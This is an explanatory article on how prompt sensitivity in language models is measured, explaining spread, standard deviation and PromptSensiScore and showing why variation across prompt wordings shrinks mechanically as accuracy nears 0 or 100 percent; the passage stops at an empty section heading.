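# Telling lower prompt sensitivity apart from higher accuracy in language models

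## What prompt sensitivity is and why its decline is disputed

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words or layouts, yet the model may answer only one correctly. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use the term prompt sensitivity for how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of the request.

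Prompt sensitivity affects research as well as everyday use. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and have often used only one wording for each task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions and found that the models' scores and rankings changed with the wording. Some later work suggests that newer models largely no longer have this problem. That is hard to establish because newer models also answer more questions correctly, and if a model is nearly always right, its answers can't vary much.

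### One question in three layouts

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiple-choice question about animals as an example. The first two layouts below follow that example, and the third replaces the letters with numbers.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| P1 | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs? Answers: A. chickens B. dogs C. frogs D. turtles |
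| P2 | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs? ANSWERS: A. chickens B. dogs C. frogs D. turtles |
| P3 | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs? Answers: (1) chickens (2) dogs (3) frogs (4) turtles |

In their example, the model correctly chooses dogs under the first layout but switches to chickens when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS". Numbering the options can matter just as much. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that switching from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of elementary science questions.

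Prompt variants are wordings or formats of the same question that leave the correct answer unchanged. Some changes are hard to classify. Under P3, the right animal is still the dog, but the expected reply is now "2" instead of "B". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) strictly requires variants to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method, because otherwise they may not measure the same thing. P3 would not qualify under that rule. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, are more permissive and generate formats by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. Two studies can therefore both report prompt sensitivity but test different kinds of changes.

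### The table behind the measures

Most measures of prompt sensitivity start from a table. Each row is a question, each column is a prompt variant, and each cell holds 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Here is an invented example with four questions and three prompts.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | Share of prompt pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
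| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy per prompt | 50% | 50% | 75% | |

Accuracy per prompt is the average of a column. Mean accuracy is the average of all twelve cells, here 7/12 or 58.3 percent.

Spread is a model's accuracy under the best prompt variant minus its accuracy under the worst. A model that scores 75% with its best prompt and 50% with its worst has a spread of 25 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues, who define spread this way, found spreads of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. Because spread depends only on the best and worst results, one unusual prompt can make it large.

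The standard deviation across prompts, which Hua and colleagues chose, draws on every column. The three accuracies lie 8.3, 8.3 and 16.7 points from their mean. Squaring these distances, averaging the squares and taking the root gives 11.8 points. (Some software divides the sum of squares by the number of prompts minus one, which gives 14.4 here. With a dozen prompts the two versions differ by less than 5 percent.)

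Both measures use column averages, so opposite changes on individual questions can cancel. P1 and P2 each score 50 percent, but their results differ on questions 2 and 3. A study with only those two prompts would report a spread of zero.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a measure that works along the rows, PromptSensiScore or PSS. For one question, take every pair of prompts and note the absolute difference in correctness: 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong, 1 if only one is right. Average over the pairs, then average over the questions. When a model answers a question correctly under c of K prompts, the value for that question is

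2 × c × (K − c) / (K × (K − 1)).

For question 2 this is 2 × 2 × 1 / (3 × 2), or 2/3. The whole table has a PSS of (0 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.33. When every answer is either right or wrong, PSS is the disagreement rate, the chance that two different, randomly chosen prompt variants of a question differ in correctness. In Zhuo and colleagues' twelve-prompt examples, a question with one wrong answer gets 0.17 and a question with three gets 0.41. They generally regard a model with a PSS below 0.1 as highly robust, but say some tasks, such as coding assistance, may require more robustness.

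Question 4 adds nothing to PSS, just like question 1, even though the model never solves question 4. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) objects to giving a model credit for failing consistently. The thesis reports both an ordinary measure of variation across prompts and one restricted to questions that the model solves under at least one prompt. Applying the same restriction to PSS would raise the value for this table from 0.33 to 0.44.

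### Asking differently and asking again

The same prompt often gives a different result when it is run again, which the table does not account for. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that repeated runs differ even under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable word. If a model solved question 2 half the time whatever the wording, that question's row would be an arbitrary mix of ones and zeros, and PSS would usually be above zero even though the prompt had no effect.

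In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency and prompt robustness separately in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. To measure consistency, they run an identical task several times and score how stable the outcome is. To measure prompt robustness, they reword the task and divide the accuracy on the rewordings by the original accuracy. For example, one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".

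To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a probability of success for each question under each prompt, instead of a single 1 or 0. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) estimates such probabilities from 20 samples per question and condition, but its experiments add irrelevant text before a question without changing the question's wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the total variance into question difficulty, prompt effect and run-to-run variation. It treats its estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound because that estimate can include some run-to-run variation. The same caution applies to Zhuo and colleagues and Hua and colleagues, who used greedy decoding to make their results repeatable.

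### The claim and its rivals

The disputed claim is that newer language models react less to prompt wording than older ones did. Hua and colleagues come close to this claim, concluding from seven models, the newest from April 2025, that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed. Zhuo and colleagues report greater robustness in larger models. Qin and colleagues report the same, using a measure based on the models' internal scores rather than on correct answers.

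Other authors disagree. Sadrieh, drawing on earlier studies, argues that larger models and standard instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses) improve accuracy but leave sensitivity largely unchanged. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that sensitivity has changed form, because later models may need fewer carefully built examples but can still be affected by phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

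Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, found that elaborate prompting helped GPT-4o less than it had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Qwen models continued to benefit from some techniques. Those techniques add worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, so the findings concern how much models benefit from extra help rather than how sensitive they are to small changes in a prompt. A model could stop needing such help and still get a question wrong because a heading is capitalized.

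If a newer model shows a smaller spread or a lower PSS, the simplest explanation other than lower prompt sensitivity is higher accuracy. A model that answers every question correctly under every prompt has a spread, a standard deviation and a PSS of zero, and so does a model that answers none correctly under any prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting low instability together with baseline accuracy. They cite GPT-4.1, which scored 3.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, so its answers had little room to get worse. Scores near 100 percent similarly have little room to rise.

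Studies may also use different samples of prompts. Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random for each task in their main comparison and describe the resulting spreads as lower bounds, since adding a format can't narrow the gap between best and worst. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts into twelve templates. Zhuo and colleagues wrote twelve by hand, some of which assign the model a role or offer it emotional encouragement. If an older model's figure comes from one of these collections and a newer model's from another, the prompts alone may explain the difference.

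Measured sensitivity can also fall if newer models have merely become better at replying in the form that a rigid scoring rule expects, even though their underlying answers vary as much as before. Many evaluations use a program that searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form, or that compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. With the probability method, Hua and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.28 across prompts for Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge. When a second language model instead judged whether each written reply matched the correct answer, Gemma-2's standard deviation on the same templates dropped to 0.005. Hua and colleagues, however, think rigid scoring has become a bigger problem as models reply in freer and more varied forms, which would make newer models look worse than they are.

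Finally, the benchmark may be too easy to reveal much prompt sensitivity. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about 96 percent on ARC-Challenge in the same study, so only about one answer in 25 was wrong. Human annotators also marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each of several benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, correctness was identical under all twelve templates for 86 percent of the questions, compared with 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the gap is wide, and a study using only ARC-Challenge would have made the same model look far steadier. This explanation overlaps with the one from accuracy, but adjusting the formula can't fix a nearly solved benchmark, which needs harder questions.

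Several of these explanations can hold at once, and none of them excludes a real gain in robustness.

### What is at stake for someone with one wording

A person who asks a model a question normally uses one wording and doesn't see how the model would answer others. In automated work there may be nobody to try a second phrasing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a changed answer at a single step can trigger an irreversible action or affect later decisions. A falling PSS can seem to show that another phrasing would seldom have changed the answer, even when this isn't true of wrong answers.

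When two prompts disagree, one answer is right and the other wrong, so half of PSS is the chance that the first prompt fails where the second would have succeeded. Dividing this chance by the error rate gives the share of wrong answers that another randomly chosen prompt variant would have got right. For the table above, that share is 0.167 / 0.417, or 40 percent.

In an invented example, an older model has a mean accuracy of 70 percent and a PSS of 0.20, while a newer one has 94 percent and 0.04. Measured sensitivity has fallen by four fifths, but the share of wrong answers that another wording would have corrected is one third for both models (0.10 / 0.30 for the older and 0.02 / 0.06 for the newer). Users of the newer model benefit from seeing far fewer errors, but each error is as likely as before to depend on how they phrased the question.

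A more accurate model can also be much more sensitive to its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Zhuo and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 79.8 percent and a PSS of 0.15 for GPT-4o, against 70.8 percent and 0.07 for the open model Llama3-70B-Instruct. By the same arithmetic, switching to another of the twelve prompts would have turned about 37 percent of GPT-4o's failures into successes, but only 12 percent of Llama's. It would also have turned about 9 percent of GPT-4o's successes into failures, compared with 5 percent of Llama's. Zhuo and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual problems. Llama tended to fail the problems that were hard for it under every template, while GPT-4o often solved its hard problems under some. A programmer who tests the code and rephrases after a failure would do better with GPT-4o. One who runs the first answer without testing it will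 also see fewer errors from GPT-4o, but its success with one phrasing is weaker evidence that it will succeed with the next.

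## Why variation across prompts shrinks as accuracy nears 100 percent

When a model answers a question differently under two prompts, at least one answer is wrong, so a model that makes few mistakes can do this on only a few questions. This follows from arithmetic and holds for any model and any set of prompts. High accuracy also limits how much whole-benchmark scores can differ between prompts, but that limit is much looser, and those scores usually converge for a different reason.

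### How often two prompts can disagree

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two prompts and gets 4 wrong with one and 6 wrong with the other. If it misses no question under both prompts, the prompts disagree on 10 questions, the maximum possible. If the 4 questions are all among the 6, the prompts can disagree on as few as 2. The disagreement rate of two prompts therefore lies between the difference and the sum of their error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves the upper limit for a related case, two image classifiers from separate training runs.

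With more than two prompts, each prompt's error rate enters the same number of pairs, so averaging over all pairs gives twice the average error rate:

disagreement rate ≤ 2 × (1 − mean accuracy).

The same limit applies to PSS. Zhuo and colleagues generally count a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, but when mean accuracy is above 95 percent, the limit is below 0.1, so every model counts as highly robust regardless of how it responds to different prompts. GPT-4.1-mini averaged about 96 percent on ARC-Challenge in Hua and colleagues' tests, so its PSS could not have exceeded 0.08. Liu and Chu still used PSS in 2026, with the same twelve templates.

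A hypothetical model shows how easy the threshold is to meet when accuracy is high. It answers 100 questions under twelve prompts with a mean accuracy of 95 percent, so 60 of its 1,200 answers are wrong. If the 60 mistakes fall on 60 different questions, the model fails each of those questions under one of the twelve prompts, which gives each a value of 0.167. The other 40 questions have a value of zero, so PSS is 0.10, the highest that 60 mistakes can produce. With one or two fewer mistakes, the model would count as highly robust, even though more than half of the questions would still have a prompt that makes it fail.

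Chance agreement leads to nearly the same number. Research on image recognition has long had to deal with this, because two accurate observers agree on most pictures even if they have nothing else in common. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates how often two independent observers with accuracies p and q would both be right or both be wrong:

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Two observers who are each 95 percent accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated would be expected to agree 90.5 percent of the time, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. At 71.9 percent accuracy, they would still agree about 60 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to one model under two prompts. If the model were 95 percent accurate under each prompt and its mistakes were unrelated, its disagreement rate would be 0.095, which would pass Zhuo and colleagues' threshold. At 100 percent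 accuracy, the usual correction for chance agreement divides by zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains intuitively that without errors, nobody can check whether errors coincide.

The same PSS can indicate more stable behavior when accuracy is well below 100 percent. On HumanEval, Zhuo and colleagues measured a PSS of 0.10 for Llama3-8B-Instruct at a mean accuracy of 54.7 percent. With twelve prompts and that accuracy, PSS could have been as high as 0.54, so 0.10 is evidence of fairly stable behavior. A model with 95 percent accuracy and the same PSS would be as unstable as its accuracy permits.

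Actual disagreement can be well below the limit set by accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier to an accuracy of about 91.7 percent. Two runs could have disagreed on up to 16.7 percent of the pictures, but they disagreed on about 8 percent. Two imperfect models can even agree on every example, including the ones they get wrong, so the researchers warn against inferring disagreement from accuracy. A model with low accuracy can therefore still have a low PSS, even though high accuracy rules out a high one.

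The formula also needs the mean accuracy over all prompt variants, which is often lower than the accuracy under the original wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases after filtering out those that changed the meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini answered 94.9 percent correctly in the original wording but averaged only 89.6 percent over all wordings. The first figure would put the limit on the disagreement rate at 0.10, but the correct limit, based on the second, is 0.21. A reader who takes the accuracy from a leaderboard and the sensitivity from a paraphrase study can therefore calculate a limit that is too low.

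### The same limit for variance

Some studies report variance instead of disagreement. If a model answers a question correctly under a share p of the prompts, the variance of correctness for that question is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is correct under half of the prompts and zero when it is correct under all or none of them. The within-question variance is the average of these values over all questions.

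The variance of all the ones and zeros in the table of answers depends only on the mean accuracy a and equals a × (1 − a). It splits exactly into two parts:

a × (1 − a) = within-question variance + between-question variance.

Since neither part can be negative, the within-question variance is at most a × (1 − a). The earlier table of four questions and three prompts had a mean accuracy of 7/12, so its total variance is 7/12 × 5/12, or 0.243. Of this, 0.111 lies within questions and 0.132 between them. The within-question part would equal the total only if the model solved every question under the same share of prompts.

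For a mean accuracy of 50 percent the limit is 0.25, for 95 percent it is 0.0475 and for 99 percent 0.0099. A model that improves from 50 to 95 percent must therefore end up with less than a fifth of the within-question variance that it could have had before. (This is also why a × (1 − a) suggests itself as a divisor when researchers want to normalize the measure.)

With K prompts, PSS equals the within-question variance multiplied by 2K / (K − 1). For the small table, that factor is 3, so a variance of 0.111 gives a PSS of 0.33. As the number of prompts grows, the factor approaches 2 and the highest possible PSS approaches 2 × a × (1 − a), which is the rate at which two prompts with independent results would disagree.

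### Benchmark scores can still lie far apart

The accuracies under the different prompts are numbers between 0 and 1 with mean a. The Bhatia–Davis inequality limits the variance of bounded numbers to (highest possible value − mean) × (mean − lowest possible value), which here is a × (1 − a), the same formula as for single questions. However, researchers report the standard deviation or the spread of benchmark scores, and the square root of a small variance is much larger than the variance itself. At a mean of 95 percent, the standard deviation across prompts can be as high as 21.8 points, and at 99 percent it can still be 9.9 points. Twenty prompts would reach the first of these values if nineteen scored 100 percent and one scored zero.

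Spread has even more room. With twelve prompts and a mean of 95 percent, the scores fall short of perfection by 12 × 5 = 60 points in total. Nothing prevents a single prompt from accounting for all 60. Eleven prompts then score 100 percent and one scores 40. In general, with K prompts,

spread ≤ K × (1 − mean accuracy),

up to the obvious maximum of 100 points. Every additional prompt loosens this limit. At 95 percent it is 10 points for two prompts and 50 points for the ten formats that Sclar and colleagues drew per task. To push the limit below 5 points with twelve prompts, a model needs a mean accuracy above 99.58 percent.

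The model with one disastrous prompt has a PSS of 0.10, the same as the model above whose 60 mistakes fell on 60 different questions. If the second model's mistakes are divided evenly, five to a prompt, every prompt scores 95 percent and the spread is zero. At this accuracy, then, changes on single questions must shrink, but the spread between prompts need not.

A single prompt can ruin a model's score, usually because of the format of the reply. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) included two prompts that stated the correct answer as a number. Both Flan-T5 models in the study failed with these prompts, and the larger one's outputs showed that it tended to reply in words where the scoring expected a number. The other models in the study did not have this problem.

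### The curve that compresses scores

Most sets of prompts contain no such outlier, yet their scores move closer together long before the limit on spread requires it, probably because of the shape of the curve relating log-odds to accuracy.

A language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. If one wording raises the correct answer's score by d and leaves the other scores unchanged, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by e^d. The log-odds therefore rise by exactly d, whether the model was undecided or nearly certain. But the change in the probability of a correct answer depends heavily on where the model started, because probability plotted against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

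If a helpful prompt adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer and a harmful one subtracts 0.5, a model with a baseline accuracy of 50 percent scores 62.2 percent with the first and 37.8 percent with the second, a spread of 24.5 points. The same shifts in log-odds give a model at 95 percent scores of 96.9 and 92.0 percent, a spread of 4.9 points. At 99 percent, the spread is 1.0 point.

| Accuracy | Largest possible PSS, 12 prompts | Largest possible spread, 12 prompts | Spread from a shift of ±0.5 in log-odds |
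|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 100 points | 24.5 points |
| 80% | 0.35 | 100 points | 16.0 points |
| 90% | 0.19 | 100 points | 9.2 points |
| 95% | 0.10 | 60 points | 4.9 points |
| 99% | 0.02 | 12 points | 1.0 point |

The slope of the logistic curve at accuracy a is a × (1 − a), which is also the upper limit on the variance. For small shifts, the spread in accuracy between prompts is roughly this slope times their distance in log-odds.

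If an older model scores 80 percent with a spread of 16 points across prompts, and a newer one scores 95 percent with a spread of 5, the smaller spread is what one would expect if prompts affected both models equally. Only a spread clearly below 5 points would suggest that the newer model is less sensitive to prompts, and even that inference rests on two assumptions.

The table assumes that all questions are equally hard, but benchmarks mix easy and hard ones. Suppose a model is certain to answer 90 percent of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its accuracy is also 95 percent, but a shift of ±0.5 in log-odds affects only the uncertain questions and produces a spread of 2.4 points, half the figure in the table. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in spread because their mistakes are distributed differently across questions.

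The other assumption is that prompts shift the log-odds of strong and weak models by similar amounts, which may not hold. A capitalized heading might shift a weak model's log-odds by 0.5 and a strong model's by only 0.1, and that would be a real gain in robustness. The curve only gives the variation to expect if the shifts are similar, to compare with the variation observed.

Zhuo and colleagues ran three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge, using their twelve templates, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its preferred option. The models were more confident on questions where their results stayed the same across prompts than on questions where they changed. Much the same reasoning applies here, even though greedy decoding involves no random sampling. A rewording can change the answer only if it eliminates the preferred option's lead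 over the others, and that lead is large when the model is confident. Zhuo and colleagues go further and describe prompt sensitivity as an outward sign of the model's confidence. If they are right, a model's answers can become more consistent because the model has grown more confident, even if the wording affects it as much as before.

### The same compression near zero

Variation across prompts also shrinks as accuracy nears 0 percent. Two prompts can disagree on a question only if one of them leads to a correct answer, so the disagreement rate is at most 2 × mean accuracy. Every model with a mean accuracy below 5 percent therefore meets the 0.1 threshold. GPT-4.1, at 3.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, could not have had a PSS above 0.08. The S-shaped curve is also symmetrical, so a shift of ±0.5 in log-odds produces a spread of 4.9 points around 5 percent and 1.0 point around 1 percent.

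Measured sensitivity can rise and then fall while the effect of the prompts stays the same. On a difficult benchmark, successive models might score 10, 50 and 90 percent. If prompts shifted each model's log-odds of a correct answer by ±0.5, the spreads in accuracy would be 9.2, 24.5 and 9.2 points. Someone comparing these spreads would wrongly conclude that sensitivity got worse from the first model to the second and then improved in the third.

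Faghih and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on the original wording of questions with the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one wording. Across their benchmarks, the gap tends to widen as accuracy rises to middling levels, then narrow for the strongest models. They suggest that stronger models retrieve what they know more reliably, which may be true, but the narrowing alone can't establish it. Within the Qwen 3 family on GSM8K, the share of questions with inconsistent results falls by 65 percent, from 47.6 percent for the smallest model to 16.5 percent for the largest. The average error rate falls proportionally more, by 73 percent, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent.

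The floor exists only because the measure counts correctness. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B and LLaMA-3.1 8B both averaged about 1 percent correct, so their disagreement rates for correctness could not exceed about 2 percent. Under the three labels, Qwen's results were inconsistent on 47.2 percent of the questions and LLaMA's on 4.2 percent. Qwen must have switched between answering wrongly and not answering on many questions, and scoring those responses only as correct or not correct would have made them look perfectly stable.

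On multiple-choice tests, a model with accuracy near chance can have high or low prompt sensitivity. With four options, a model that guesses at random under each prompt is right 25 percent of the time and has a disagreement rate of 0.375. A model that always picks the same option number is also right about 25 percent of the time, but its disagreement rate is zero if the order of the options doesn't change.

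Variation across prompts shrinks near 100 percent accuracy, which helps in interpreting *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in the original wording and five paraphrases, and measured how often a model chose the same option in all six. Consistency formed a U when plotted against accuracy. The two were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and positively correlated (0.79) among larger models.

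The ceiling explains the right-hand arm of the U, since two different choices can't both be correct. The left-hand arm needs another explanation. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that weak models repeat an answer without really understanding the question, and their accuracy figures support this. Four of the weakest models have the same score as one another, to the nearest percent, on each of the six benchmarks, as would happen if all four always chose the same option number.

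### What a correlation with accuracy can show

A 2023 study by Lu and colleagues found an early example of accuracy and sensitivity moving in opposite directions. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2, mainly on five tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The prompts ranged from the bare input to versions with instructions, background knowledge or step-by-step reasoning. For each input, they made altered copies by replacing some words, ran the model on all of them, and defined sensitivity as the share of predictions that differed from the most common one. If a model predicts "acceptable" for seven of ten versions of a sentence, its sensitivity for that sentence is 0.3.

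Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy and sensitivity over the tasks for each combination of model and prompt. Across these combinations, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was −0.88. They concluded that sensitivity can stand in for accuracy when no answer key is available.

That figure comes from runs in which the models chose their answers partly at random. When they always gave the most probable answer, the correlation weakened to −0.55. The weaker figure is probably the better guide, because random choice adds most variation when the options are almost equally likely, and models also tend to get those questions wrong. The prompts that gave away the answer also affect the correlation, since a model that can copy the answer will be both accurate and consistent. GPT-JT-6B's sensitivity was between 0 and 3 percent with such a prompt, compared with 28 to 49 percent with an ordinary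 instruction.

Lu and colleagues held the prompt fixed and altered the question. Replacing words in a question can change its correct answer, and a good model should then change its reply. This seems to have happened in their tests. If the correct answer had stayed the same and accuracy had been measured on every version, sensitivity could not have exceeded the error rate, because the most common prediction is at least as frequent as the correct one. On CommonsenseQA, however, Flan-T5-11B had an error rate of 0.19 and a sensitivity of 0.34. The strict limit therefore can't explain the correlation, though the S-shaped curve still may.

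Even in a study with ordinary prompt variants, a strong negative correlation between accuracy and variation across prompts would be weak evidence that more accurate models are less sensitive to prompts. The following table contains three invented groups of five models, with accuracies from 50 to 90 percent. In one group, prompts shift the log-odds of a correct answer by ±0.5 for every model. In another, the shift shrinks from ±0.7 to ±0.3 as accuracy rises, so more accurate models are less sensitive. In the remaining group, it grows from ±0.4 to ±0.6, so more accurate models are more sensitive.

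| Accuracy | Spread, equal prompt effect | Spread, shrinking prompt effect | Spread, growing prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.5 | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| 60% | 23.6 | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| 70% | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.4 | 11.1 |
| Correlation with accuracy | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.80 |

All three correlations are strongly negative, even the one for models that become more sensitive as they improve. A correlation of −0.88 could therefore occur in any of the three cases.

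The pattern can disappear in the middle of the accuracy scale, where the curve is nearly flat. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared models whose accuracies on medical questions were between 33 and 65 percent. Over that range a × (1 − a) stays between 0.22 and 0.25, so accuracy alone should hardly affect consistency, and the study found no clear positive correlation between the two. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and also the least accurate. The study describes consistency and accuracy as independent dimensions, which is reasonable for these models but would not hold for a group with accuracies above 90 percent.

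A more recent correlation has the same weakness as the one from 2023. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, some with typing errors, vaguer wording or irrelevant background. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average grade had a lower standard deviation across their eleven versions, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 70 percent of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law of prompt stability.

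Much of this relationship between average score and variation can arise simply because the scale has a maximum. Bad answers, whatever their cause, both lower the average and increase the variation. Suppose good answers generally receive about 94 points. If ten versions of an instruction get 94 and one gets 50, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 12.6. If six of the eleven get 50, the mean drops to 70 and the standard deviation rises to 21.9, which is almost exactly on the fitted line.

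In an experiment that is more informative than their correlation, Xie and colleagues also rewrote prompts to include precise technical terms and explicit directions. Variation fell by 40.7 percent on programming tasks, while average grades on the tasks they tested stayed the same or improved. Where the average stayed the same, the reduction can't be explained by accuracy getting closer to 100 percent.

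## How high or stable averages hide brittleness on single questions

Opposite changes on single questions can cancel in the average, as they did for P1 and P2 in the four-question table. A nearly solved benchmark can also hide brittleness, because most of its questions are so easy for the model that no reasonable rewording changes the result.

### Opposite changes cancel

Suppose a rewording changes a model's answers from right to wrong on a share b of the questions and from wrong to right on a share r. Accuracy changes by r − b, while the share of questions with a different result is r + b.

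Average accuracy can change little while the results on many single questions change. Faghih and colleagues compared the result for each question's original wording with the most common result over all its wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 52.3 to 52.7 percent, but the result changed on 16.5 percent of the questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell by 2.3 points and the result changed on 21.8 percent of the questions. These figures include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Correctness can have changed on at most 15.9 percent of the SimpleQA questions.

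Choosing the most accurate prompt doesn't guarantee stable answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested many candidate prompts for one clinical task with the open model Llama 3 70B, and measured how often the answers changed when each prompt was paraphrased. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often their answers changed, and some of the most accurate prompts were unstable.

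### Meaningless text before the question

In the most detailed study of cancellation, Zhang and colleagues placed long strings of made-up words before benchmark questions. They used ten of these contexts, each about 21,000 characters long and irrelevant to every question. They took up to 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Eight models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, answered each question 20 times without context and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts.

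For each question, the researchers subtracted the success rate without context from the success rate with it. The average of these differences is the change in accuracy. Instability is the average of their absolute values, so gains and losses on different questions add up instead of cancelling. Worst-tail loss is the average drop among the 10% of questions whose success rates fell the most.

In an invented set of ten questions, one question falls from 18 correct answers out of 20 to 8, another rises from 6 to 16, and the rest stay the same. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 10 percent and worst-tail loss is 50 percent.

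In twenty trials, a model with an 80 percent chance of solving a question may succeed 17 times in one batch and 14 times in the next. Because instability is calculated from absolute values, these chance differences add to it. Chance affects worst-tail loss even more, since that measure selects the questions that happened to fall furthest. To estimate the size of this error, Zhang and colleagues drew at random from the answers given without context, treated some draws as the baseline and others as the ten contexts, and calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times to estimate what the measures would average if context had no effect, then subtracted those averages from the observed values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this reduced instability from 6.7 to 4.6 percent and worst-tail loss from 36.8 to 26.2 percent.

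As a check, they chose the worst questions using half of the trials and measured the loss on the other half. This gave 29.0 percent for GPT-5.4, so the corrected figure doesn't seem to exaggerate the damage. The corrected results on MMLU-Pro, in percent or percentage points, are:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
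| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of gains and losses canceling out. Its accuracy didn't change, but an instability of 4.3 percent means that it lost about 2.15 points on some questions and gained as much on others. GPT-5.4 lost about 3.4 points on some questions and gained about 1.3 on others, which produced its overall drop of 2.1. Average accuracy can even rise while performance on some questions gets much worse. On GPQA Diamond, the irrelevant text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points, but its worst-tail loss was 21.5 percent.

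Some of the failures are surprisingly basic. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 20 in a run without context. In a run with context, it correctly divided 22 by 2 to get 11, but then added 9 and got 19.

Different models were fragile on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes per question was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's trials into two halves, the changes in each half had an average correlation of 0.73, so random error can't explain the lack of correlation between models. Each model therefore has a fairly stable set of fragile questions, but knowing one model's set hardly helps to predict another's.

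Instability, a measure closely related to prompt sensitivity, still lets some changes cancel out. It averages over the ten contexts before taking absolute values, so a question that one context helps and another harms by the same amount counts as unchanged.

### When low instability is informative

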